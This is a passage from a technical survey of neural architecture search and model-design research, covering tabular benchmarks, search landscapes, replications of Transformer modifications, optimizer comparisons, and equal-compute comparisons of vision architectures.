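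Each of these rules removed a huge number of designs after a few hundred short training runs, which would be impossible if good designs were scattered at random. The experiment used random sampling to find regularities, which people then turned into rules. The ties between algorithms and random sampling in expert-built spaces therefore don't show that learning from past trials is useless, because much of that learning had already gone into building the spaces. Yu and colleagues note that an earlier study by Radosavovic's team found similar population statistics on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that such rules can carry over from small images to larger ones.

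An AI system can now help narrow the range of designs to search. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an AI agent built the design spaces for six tasks, and three algorithms then searched them. Evolutionary search, which makes small changes to the better designs found so far, won on three tasks, random search won on the other three, and a gradient-based method related to DARTS won none. The paper infers that the agent's spaces contain many strong designs.

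### Where guided search wins

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, removes most of the expert's contribution by using a search space with no built-in layers, convolutions or training method. Each candidate is a short program made of basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, and it has to specify how to make predictions and how to learn from examples. Real and colleagues measured how often random search solved simple learning tasks, and found that good programs could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$.

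Evolution did far better than random sampling, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. It keeps a population of programs, repeatedly copies a good one with a random change, such as an added or altered instruction, and drops the oldest. Starting from empty programs, it discovered small two-layer neural networks and backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error. When Real and colleagues ran it on simplified image tasks, it also rediscovered several techniques that human researchers use.

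Evolution can find solutions even when they are rare, but only if some partly working programs score better than useless ones and are a few changes away from something better still. However, the tasks were small enough that each program took little compute to test, so the search could try enormous numbers of them. The programs it found were also far simpler than the networks researchers were already using.

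Guided search also beat random search in a smaller experiment. *Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) compared random search with four algorithms that build a network one choice at a time and spend more trials on promising beginnings. The network that random search selected had a test loss of 0.88, while those from the four guided searches had losses of 0.54 to 0.70. But an existing hand-designed network had a loss of 0.57, better than all but one of the guided searches, and the comparison gives only one result per method. Random designs also did poorly in *AutoMem* (2026), which designs memory systems for AI agents. Most of the ten random designs tested there scored below an agent with no memory system.

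Reviews of the field still disagree about random search. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes it as less efficient than guided methods. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) says random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the settings. Which works better probably depends on the design space. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), which covers 25 combinations of design space and dataset, found that algorithms that do well on the two most popular benchmarks do not necessarily do well on others.

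### What became of the winning designs

Guided search has also produced popular networks, though it is hard to say how much of their success came from the search. For EfficientNet, published in 2019, Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le used automated search to find a small network, then enlarged it with a rule of their own that increases depth, width and image size together. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet with 8.4 times fewer weights than the best previous convolutional network. A year later, Radosavovic and colleagues reported that RegNet models beat EfficientNets under comparable training while running up to five times faster on GPUs.

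In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to look for better Transformers, starting with the ordinary one. The resulting Evolved Transformer matched the translation quality of the original large model with 37.6% fewer weights. Google used it in its chatbot Meena in 2020, but most later language models stayed closer to the original design.

In 2021, So and colleagues introduced Primer, which they found by using evolution to edit the low-level program that defines a Transformer language model. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes. One squares the output of ReLU, a common activation function, and the other adds a small convolution inside the attention step. At 500 million weights, Primer needed about a quarter of the compute to match the Transformer they compared it with, a compute-equivalent gain of 4. At 1.9 billion weights, it needed a third of the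 compute to perform equally well on new tasks after seeing one example. Primer as a whole did not replace the Transformer, but Nvidia used the squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models.

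## Complete measurements of small design spaces

If a design space is small enough, researchers can train every design in it and store the results in a table, called a tabular benchmark. Anyone can then look up a design's accuracy instead of training it, which cuts a search from months to seconds. The table also shows which design is best, how many local peaks in accuracy there are, and where each hill-climb ends.

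### Two complete tables

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) published the first large table. Every network in it stacks nine copies of one cell inside a fixed frame, so only the cell varies. A cell has an input, an output, up to five nodes in between, and at most nine connections. Each of the nodes in between does a large convolution, a small convolution or max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each patch of the image.

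A description of a cell consists of 21 yes-or-no choices, one for each possible connection, and a choice among three operations for each of the five nodes. That makes $2^{21} \times 3^5$, or about 510 million, descriptions. Many of them break the rules or describe the same computation as another, and removing these leaves 423,624 designs. Ying and colleagues trained each design on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, with three runs at each length. The five million runs would have taken one of Google's TPU chips more than 100 years.

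Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a smaller table that covers three sets of images. Their cell has four nodes and six connections. Each connection has one of five options: a large convolution, a small convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, or nothing. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs, although *NAS-Bench-Suite* counts only 6,466 that differ in what they compute. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-16-120 (images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels).

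*Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre, 2023) lists about 20 benchmarks of this kind. The largest spaces contain far too many designs to train them all, so researchers train a sample and often fit a model to predict the scores of the rest.

| Benchmark | Designs in the space | Designs trained | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 423,624 | All | Images |
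| NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 | All | Images |
| NATS-Bench, layer sizes | 32,768 | All | Images |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 | 7,352 | All | Seven vision tasks |
| NAS-Bench-ASR | 8,242 | All | Speech recognition |
| NAS-Bench-301 (the DARTS space) | $10^{18}$ | About 60,000 | Images |
| NAS-Bench-NLP | $10^{53}$ | 14,322 | Text |

### How common good designs are

The best design in NAS-Bench-101 classified 94.32% of test images correctly, averaged over three runs. Ying and colleagues report that more than half of the designs scored above 90%, so the median is less than 4.4 percentage points below the best. Cells modeled on ResNet and Inception, two well-known human designs, scored 93.12% and 92.95%. Lopes and colleagues found that NAS-Bench-101, NAS-Bench-201 and TransNAS-Bench-101 each have many designs that score near the top and a long tail of poor ones.

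The best designs are much rarer. In NAS-Bench-101, only 11 other designs had an average accuracy within two standard errors of the top design's, which is too close for three noisy training runs to tell them apart reliably. These 12 designs make up about one in 35,000 of the designs in the benchmark. A random search would need about 106,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

In Dong and Yang's results, the gap between a good design and the best one depends a lot on the task. The algorithms in the table below searched using only CIFAR-10, and Dong and Yang then looked up the chosen designs' results on all three sets of images. The figures for evolution and random search are averages over 500 searches.

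| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |
| ResNet | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
| Evolutionary search | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
| Random search | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| DARTS | 54.30 | 15.61 | 16.32 |

Random search came within 0.7 points of the best design on CIFAR-10 but fell about 2.5 points short on the two harder tasks. DARTS converged on a cell made entirely of skip connections, which performs terribly. Dong and Yang suggest that the default settings of DARTS suited only the design space its inventors had used.

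Ying and colleagues also ran several algorithms 500 times each on NAS-Bench-101. Evolutionary search began to beat random search after about 25 designs, and reached random search's final result in a fifth of the time. Past trials therefore carry useful information in this space, even though a random design is usually decent.

### Measuring smoothness

A common measure of smoothness uses a random walk, which starts at some design and changes one randomly chosen thing at each step. If $s_i$ is the score after $i$ steps and $\bar{s}$ is the average score, the correlation between scores $k$ steps apart is

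$$\rho(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(s_i-\bar{s})(s_{i+k}-\bar{s})]}{\operatorname{Var}(s_i)}$$

A value near 1 means that designs $k$ steps apart have similar scores, and a value near 0 means that knowing one score does not help predict the other. Huang and Li (2023), in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, measured a correlation of 0.60 after one step in NAS-Bench-101. Ying and colleagues found that the correlation becomes indistinguishable from noise once designs are more than about six changes apart. They also calculated that 35.4% of the 510 million descriptions are within six changes of one of the 12 top designs, so a large part of the space is close enough to a top design for the scores to be correlated.

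Single changes to a design also have fairly consistent effects. Replacing a large convolution with a small one lowered accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and replacing it with max pooling lowered it by 1.99 points. But some of the best cells contain max pooling, so these average effects may not hold in a particular design.

The correlation is an average over the whole space, so a landscape with a high correlation can still have many local peaks. Researchers therefore also count the peaks and measure each peak's basin, the set of starting designs from which hill-climbing ends at that peak. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) lists both among the properties that strongly affect a search.

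### How noise creates false peaks

In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) ran the simplest form of hill-climbing on NAS-Bench-201. This method scores all the neighbors of the current design and moves to the best one, repeating until it reaches a local peak. Two designs are neighbors if they differ in one operation, so each design has 24 neighbors.

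They started a climb from each of the 15,625 designs and repeated the experiment with three kinds of scores: the average of a design's three training runs on CIFAR-10, the result of a single run, and a random number. The random scores served as a control, because with them a design's score gives no information about the scores of similar designs.

| Scores | Local peaks | Average steps | Starts that reached the best design |
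|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 5.36 | 47.4% |
| Single run | 55 | 4.97 | 6.71% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 2.56 | 0.717% |

A hill climb of about five steps tries roughly 120 designs. Hill-climbing found the best design 47.4% of the time when it used averaged scores and 6.71% of the time when it used scores from single runs. The same number of random draws would include the best design less than 1% of the time. When the scores were random numbers, hill-climbing had no real advantage over random draws, as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts.

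Averaging three runs triples the training needed for each trial, but here it raised the success rate sevenfold. Part of that difference may come from a change in the target, which is the design with the highest score in the table. With single runs, that can be a mediocre design that scored well by chance, and the scores of neighboring designs would not lead a hill-climbing search toward it.

White and colleagues also derived a formula for the expected number of peaks. Suppose there are $n$ designs with $s$ neighbors each, $p(x)$ is the distribution of losses, and $q(x)$ is the chance that a given neighbor of a design with loss $x$ is worse than it. Then

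$$\mathbb{E}[\text{peaks}] = n\int p(x)\,q(x)^s\,dx$$

If scores are random, a space of $n$ designs with $s$ neighbors each has an expected $n/(s+1)$ peaks, or designs that beat all their neighbors. For NAS-Bench-201 this is 625, close to the measured count of 616. A design better than 90% of the others then has an 8% chance of beating all 24 neighbors ($0.9^{24}$). On a smooth landscape, a good design's neighbors are also good, so it is less likely to beat them. If its chance of beating each one were only 60%, its chance of being a peak would drop to about five in a million. Noise adds peaks because it makes neighboring scores less alike.

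White and colleagues then gave hill-climbing and four other algorithms 300 trials each. On low-noise versions of NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301, hill-climbing beat the other four, which included random search, evolution and Bayesian optimization, a method that fits a statistical model to past results to choose the next trial. With ordinary noise, hill-climbing did about as well as Bayesian optimization. On ImageNet-16-120, however, every algorithm did worse with averaged scores, which White and colleagues attribute to the very high noise in the original scores.

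Hill-climbing was less successful in most other spaces. *NAS-Bench-Suite* ranked five algorithms from 1 (best) to 5 after 200 trials each. Hill-climbing's average rank was 1.50 on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 but 3.13 on the other benchmarks, slightly behind random search at 3.06. Evolutionary search averaged 2.11 on those other benchmarks. In larger spaces, hill-climbing may use up its 200 trials on the neighbors of a few designs.

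### A map of the local peaks

Huang and Li mapped the 359,000 designs in NAS-Bench-101 that use all seven nodes and found 5,908 local peaks. Random scores would produce at least 11,000, because no design has more than 31 neighbors. Better peaks tended to have larger basins. From a random start, a climb took three steps on average, and half of all starts led to a peak better than 98.58% of the designs.

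Random search can match this result, which Huang and Li call very promising. It needs only 49 draws for an even chance of finding a design in the top 1.42%, while a hill-climb that checks every neighbor can take more than 100 trials. Hill-climbing has a clearer advantage when the goal is to find the single best design, as on NAS-Bench-201.

Progress also gets harder near the best design, because similar designs differ less in performance there and each step gains less. A search can escape from most local optima (designs that no single change improves) by making two changes at once and then continuing with single changes, but from a good local optimum this rarely leads to a better one.

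Hyperparameter landscapes look easier to search. Huang and Li mapped more than 1,500 of them, mostly for simpler methods such as decision trees, but also for a convolutional network with 6,480 combinations of settings. Most were smooth, with one main peak and a broad plateau of good settings around it. Any other peaks usually had small basins, so they would rarely trap a search.

### How far the results carry over

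The networks in these tables are small and weak by the standards of their time. The best design in NAS-Bench-101 scored 94.32% on CIFAR-10, while even the worst in Yang and colleagues' random sample from the DARTS space scored 96.18%. Much of that gap comes from longer training and a better training recipe, but the gap also shows how little a perfect search can achieve inside a narrow space. Experts had also shaped the NAS-Bench-101 space, since Ying and colleagues set its limits so that it would still contain cells like those of ResNet and Inception.

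Every design in a table gets the same training recipe, which might favor some designs over others. Ying and colleagues checked this on a separate set of tiny two-layer networks, using results for every combination of design and training settings. The ranking of designs under shared settings had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking in which each design had its own best settings. This suggests that sharing a recipe doesn't change the ranking much, but the test covered only 144 architectures, and they did not process images.

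Rankings are also less stable among the best designs than across a whole space. In NAS-Bench-101, Huang and Li found a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings of all designs after 36 and 108 epochs. Among the top 10% of designs, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.365. Short training runs are therefore good at weeding out bad designs but poor at identifying the best one. Dong and Yang similarly found that the best design on one set of images was not reliably the best on another. For NAS-Bench-201 designs, Huang and Li found that the performance landscapes for hand-gesture signals and fluid flow differed considerably from those for photographs.

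No comparable table exists for large language models. Huang and Li left out Transformers because training enough of them would take too much computation, and later studies have covered only small parts of the design space. *Predictable Scale* (2025) measured the loss of language models across a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, repeating this for networks with different shapes but the same number of weights. The best settings fell in nearly the same region for every shape, and each shape's lowest loss fell within a range of only 2.429 to 2.478. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) used a full grid of 720 hyperparameter combinations for its smallest networks and 216 for most larger ones.

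These grids mostly vary training settings, so they are little help in estimating how common good architectures are. Small language models may also be a poor guide to large ones. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), differences between architectures can almost vanish in carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion weights, so a complete table at that size might show similar results for architectures that would differ in larger models.

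## Replications of published design changes

Since 2017, researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, usually with experiments that showed an improvement. Widely used models have adopted only a few of them. If most of the reported gains were real, improving a Transformer would be easy. To check, several groups have retested the changes under equal conditions. In most of these tests, more than half of the changes made no clear difference or made the network worse.

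### Fifty-one variants of one Transformer

In the best-known test, Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google trained 51 variants of a Transformer with 223 million weights (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). Some variants only swapped the activation function or traded width for depth, while others shared weights between layers or replaced attention with convolution.

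The team wrote all the variants in one codebase, Mesh TensorFlow, and gave nearly all of them the same optimizer and hyperparameters. Where practical, they also matched the baseline's number of weights or amount of computation. They first trained each network to fill in missing stretches of web text, using 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then trained it further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. In a separate test, they trained each design from scratch to translate English into German.

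The baseline's final loss was 1.838. Fifteen variants had a lower loss, one matched it and 35 had a higher loss. To measure noise, the team also trained each design five times for an eighth of the full length. The standard deviation of the baseline's loss across those runs was 0.005. Only ten variants beat the baseline by more than three standard deviations. The table shows six of them, followed by three well-known designs that did worse than the baseline. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks and BLEU measures translation quality. Higher scores are better on both.

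| Variant | Weights (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 | 26.82 |
| Product key memory | 421 | 0.25 | 1.798 | 75.16 | 26.73 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 | 3.20 | 1.785 | 74.55 | 26.94 |
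| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 | 26.81 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.67 | 26.58 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.30 | 17.03 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 | 23.91 |

SwiGLU is a gated version of the small feed-forward network inside each Transformer layer. It computes two transformations of its input and multiplies them together, so that one scales parts of the other up or down. The four winners missing from the table are other versions of the same idea. RMSNorm simplifies the step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size, which also makes training slightly faster.

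A mixture of experts replaces the small network with many parallel ones and sends each token to only a few of them. The Switch Transformer, which sends each token to just one, had five times as many weights as the baseline but used only about 5% more computation.

The SuperGLUE scores probably exaggerate the gains. By that measure, 28 of the 51 variants beat the baseline, including one with exactly the same loss. Both deeper and shallower networks beat the baseline, which suggests that its score was low by chance.

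Narang and colleagues noticed that the successful changes tended to be minor, to add weights or slow the network down, or to come from researchers who had developed them in Mesh TensorFlow. The success of the last group could reflect favoritism, since some of the people running the comparison had invented methods that did well. But one of them had also proposed sharing weights across layers, which did badly. The team conjectures that gains depend heavily on implementation details, so a method works best in the code where its inventors refined it.

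### Was limited tuning to blame?

Narang and colleagues considered several other explanations for their results. The codebase seemed unlikely to be the cause, because one of the Transformer's inventors had created it and it had produced record results. The choice of tasks also seemed an unlikely cause, because the tasks covered most common uses of Transformers at the time. To check for programming errors, the team contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that their techniques had been implemented correctly.

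Tuning is harder to rule out, because the team took its training procedure from T5, a model with nearly the same design as the baseline, and the settings may have favored the baseline. To check this, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. Only two did better than the first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the baseline reached 2.182 after the same amount of training.

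The check covered one of the 51 designs, the Universal Transformer. Tuning did not bring its performance up to the baseline's, but did lower its loss by 0.135, more than twice the largest gain that any of the 51 variants had over the baseline at that stage. Differences in tuning could therefore hide a real improvement of the size the experiment was meant to detect.

The team argues that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that if tuning were the main problem, a few variants would have suited the fixed settings by luck. Requiring a change to work without special tuning is sensible for an engineer deciding what to adopt. But it doesn't show how many changes would help after proper tuning, which matters more for judging how hard it is to find better designs.

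### Ten architectures at several sizes

Most of the networks in that test were about the size of the baseline. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up in the same codebase, trained over 100 networks to see how the performance of ten architectures changes with size. The table shows validation loss for five of the architectures. The ordinary Transformer ranged from 16 million to 2.9 billion weights.

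| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Gated feed-forward layers | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer was slightly better than the ordinary Transformer and lightweight convolution was almost as good, but both were clearly worse at the largest size. The Performer, which uses a faster approximation of attention, improved by 0.07 between the base and large sizes, half as much as the ordinary Transformer. Gated layers were ahead by 0.12 on loss at the smallest size and level at the largest, although the largest gated network still scored higher on SuperGLUE (82.9 against 81.5).

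When Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each design's results, the ordinary Transformer's loss improved fastest with compute, even though it was not the best design at every size. A researcher who tested only tiny networks could therefore have picked a design that falls behind at larger sizes. Lower loss also did not always mean better results on language tasks. When MLP-Mixer, a design without attention in the part that reads the input, grew from small to XL, its loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61, but its score on the GLUE language tasks dropped from 65.4 to 57.3.

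These comparisons again used one set of training settings, and some designs were hard to scale up. For example, the team warns that it scaled up the largest Switch Transformer poorly. Part of the apparent failure to scale may therefore be due to settings that suited the ordinary Transformer.

### New optimizers against a tuned baseline

Many researchers have also tried to improve the optimizer. For years the standard choice was AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately, using a running record of that weight's past corrections. Researchers have often claimed that their new optimizers reach the same loss as AdamW with half the training.

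Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned each optimizer separately by hill-climbing, keeping a new hyperparameter value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They tuned all the hyperparameters this way for six combinations of network size and amount of data. They then retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale, and used a fitted formula to predict settings for the largest networks. In a test with AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search.

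To measure speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each network size $N$ as the number of training tokens $D$ grew:

$$\hat{L}_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N$$

If a new optimizer reached some loss with $D_{\text{new}}$ tokens, and the formula implies that AdamW would need $D_{\text{AdamW}}$ tokens to reach the same loss, the speedup is $D_{\text{AdamW}}/D_{\text{new}}$. For a fixed network, this ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, ignoring the optimizer's own computation.

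Much of the claimed advantage of alternative optimizers over AdamW came from weak baselines. Several earlier comparisons had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast at training a network with 100 million weights. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

The best alternatives to AdamW included Muon, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. The advantage of Muon and similar optimizers shrank from as much as 1.4 times on the smallest networks to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

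But later work suggests that the shrinkage was partly a tuning problem too. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derived rules for how each optimizer's learning rate should change as networks grow. It also made weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step, inversely proportional to the network's width. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in networks with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When the researchers instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

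Some of the original benchmark's researchers reached a similar conclusion. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a method that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduced the training behavior of a method of this kind by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule. The improvement may therefore have come from a better learning-rate schedule rather than a new design.

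The ranking also depends on how researchers run the test:

- **Batch size.** *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two other optimizers above Muon, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to smaller batches. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), the winner changed between the smallest and largest batches even after separate tuning.
- **Time.** In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the measure was training time. Muon's own calculations took over half of that time in the implementation tested, a share that faster code could reduce.
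- **Later training.** Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW does better after fine-tuning if the first stage of training used enough data.
- **The goal.** Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, tuned three optimizers separately and got similar results from all of them. Sophia had the lowest loss, Lion was fastest, and AdamW did best on benchmarks.

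### Earlier cases of weak baselines

Recurrent networks had gone through the same cycle. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned the ordinary LSTM and two newer designs with the same automatic method. On Penn Treebank, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better), compared with 59.7 for the cell that Zoph and Le's search had found and 62.2 for a recurrent highway network. Zoph and Le had reported 62.4 for their cell, in a network with more than twice as many weights. An LSTM of the same size as the tuned one had scored 78.4 in 2014, so better training and tuning had improved the LSTM by about 20 points, far more than the roughly 4 points between the best and worst of the three designs.

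Metric learning trains networks to place images of similar things close together. Papers in this field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many of them had copied a poor result for that method instead of running it properly. With equal tuning, the 2006 method scored highest on one of three image collections by a standard accuracy measure, and newer methods were modestly better on the other two.

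### How noise creates false improvements

Even with a fair baseline, picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates progress. Suppose a researcher tests 20 changes that have no effect, with one training run each, and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.005, as for Google's baseline. The 20 losses are then random draws around the same true value. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected gain of the best-looking change is

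$$\sigma \, \mathbb{E}[\max(z_1, \ldots, z_{20})] \approx 1.87 \times 0.005 \approx 0.009$$

where each $z_i$ is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the winner seems to lower the loss by 0.009 although it does nothing. If the researcher trains it again with a new seed, the expected gain is zero.

With 51 useless changes, the expected gain of the best one rises to about 0.011. Several of the 15 variants that beat Google's baseline did so by 0.011 or less, so they could easily be lucky. SwiGLU's gain of 0.049 is far too large for that. (The noise estimate comes from early in training and may be different at the end.)

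Noise also hides real improvements. If one of the 20 changes truly lowers the loss by 0.005, it will have the best measured result only about 23% of the time. That improvement would be worth roughly 5% of the compute, based on an estimate by Qiu and colleagues that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. Training every design four times would halve the noise but quadruple the compute needed.

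In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated Google's experiment with newer changes. They tested 19 changes on networks with 1.2 billion weights and averaged accuracy over 12 benchmarks. They estimated the noise from three baseline runs at 0.21 percentage points, and six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that. But even if none of the 19 changes worked, there would be a 62% chance of at least one passing a conventional 5% significance test. Only two passed a stricter test that corrects for the number of attempts, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three random seeds.

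The title reflects that count, but other results in the same study are more encouraging. The team retested seven promising changes in networks with 3 billion weights. Six of the seven had failed the stricter test, but all seven beat the larger baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. That baseline was trained only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven changes look better than they are. Still, 0.9 points is more than four times the noise measured on the smaller networks, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the gains unless the larger networks are much noisier. However, the change that ranked first of the seven at the smaller size ranked sixth at the larger one.

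### Rare improvements or poor measurements

These results may mean that real improvements are rare. Experts proposed these changes, usually after seeing them work, and most still failed when others tested them. Untested ideas presumably do worse. Google's ten clear winners also represent fewer than ten separate ideas, since five are versions of the gated layer. Four others add weights or slow training, so only gated layers and RMSNorm gave a clear gain without either drawback.

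The other reading is that improvements are common but small, and the tests miss many of them. Most of the tests used settings chosen for the baseline, few of them repeated full training runs, and a gain worth 5% of the compute would usually be too small to distinguish from noise. The seven changes that all helped at 3 billion weights and the recovery of Muon's advantage under better scaling rules both fit this reading. Twenty gains of 5% would together cut compute by a factor of about 2.7 if they combined fully.

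The evidence is stronger against large, easy gains than against small ones. None of these studies found a change that made an ordinary Transformer several times more efficient at the same size and speed. Whether small gains are common is still open, because settling it would require tuning each change separately and testing it with several random seeds at several model sizes.

### Changes that spread

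A few changes did become standard. Zhao and colleagues list four in the usual design of open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral:

- **SwiGLU**, the gated feed-forward layer.
- **RMSNorm**, the simplified normalization step.
- **Rotary positions**, which tell attention how far apart two words are by rotating the numbers that represent them.
- **Grouped-query attention**, which saves memory by letting several parts of the attention step share some of their calculations.

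Mixtures of experts have also spread, especially in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixtures of experts were all among the ten clear winners in Google's test. A fair comparison at 223 million weights had identified changes that developers later used in networks hundreds of times larger. Adoption is imperfect evidence of quality, since developers copy one another, but it suggests that small experiments can give useful guidance when the gain is well above the noise. The newer changes also had to beat a stronger baseline, because the one Zhao's team used already contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm.

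Muon is the most recent example. In 2025, Wen and colleagues named Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights which was trained with Muon, as the notable exception to the industry's reliance on AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have adopted Muon too. Smaller teams have switched after limited tests. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, reports that its team chose a combination of Muon and AdamW after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, in which the combination made training steadier than AdamW alone.

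## Comparisons of dissimilar architectures at equal compute

Most of the replication studies kept the Transformer and changed one part of it. Researchers have also compared networks that work in quite different ways, giving each about the same compute. After careful tuning, strong designs have usually performed similarly. This could be encouraging or discouraging for the search for better designs, depending on the cause.

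### Attention, convolution and neither

In 2020, nearly all the best image networks used convolution, which has the layout of an image built in. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and fed them to an almost unmodified Transformer, as if the patches were words. Their model, the Vision Transformer, has to learn even which patches are next to each other.

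Vision Transformers are at a disadvantage when training data is scarce. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared them with ResNets by training both on parts of JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million labeled images. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

To compare the designs at equal compute, the team trained seven ResNets, six Vision Transformers and five combinations of the two on the full collection. The Vision Transformers needed two to four times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five smaller image datasets. On ImageNet, for example, one Vision Transformer reached 87.12% with $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, while the largest ResNet reached 87.22% with $3.3 \times 10^{21}$.

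The combinations put a ResNet in front of a Transformer. A small one scored 84.90%, while a Vision Transformer that used twice as much compute scored 84.15%. The built-in convolution gave no advantage at the largest size, where the combination and the plain Vision Transformer both scored 87.12% with nearly equal compute.

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) then removed attention too. Its design, Mixer, alternates between two small ordinary networks, one that combines the numbers describing a single patch and one that combines information across patches. Unlike attention, Mixer combines the patches in the same proportions for every image. It came within 0.6 percentage points of the largest Vision Transformer's accuracy on ImageNet, with less than half the training time. Mixer also needed plenty of data. When both were trained on ImageNet alone, a medium-sized Mixer was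 3 points behind a similar Vision Transformer, although they fitted the training images about equally well.

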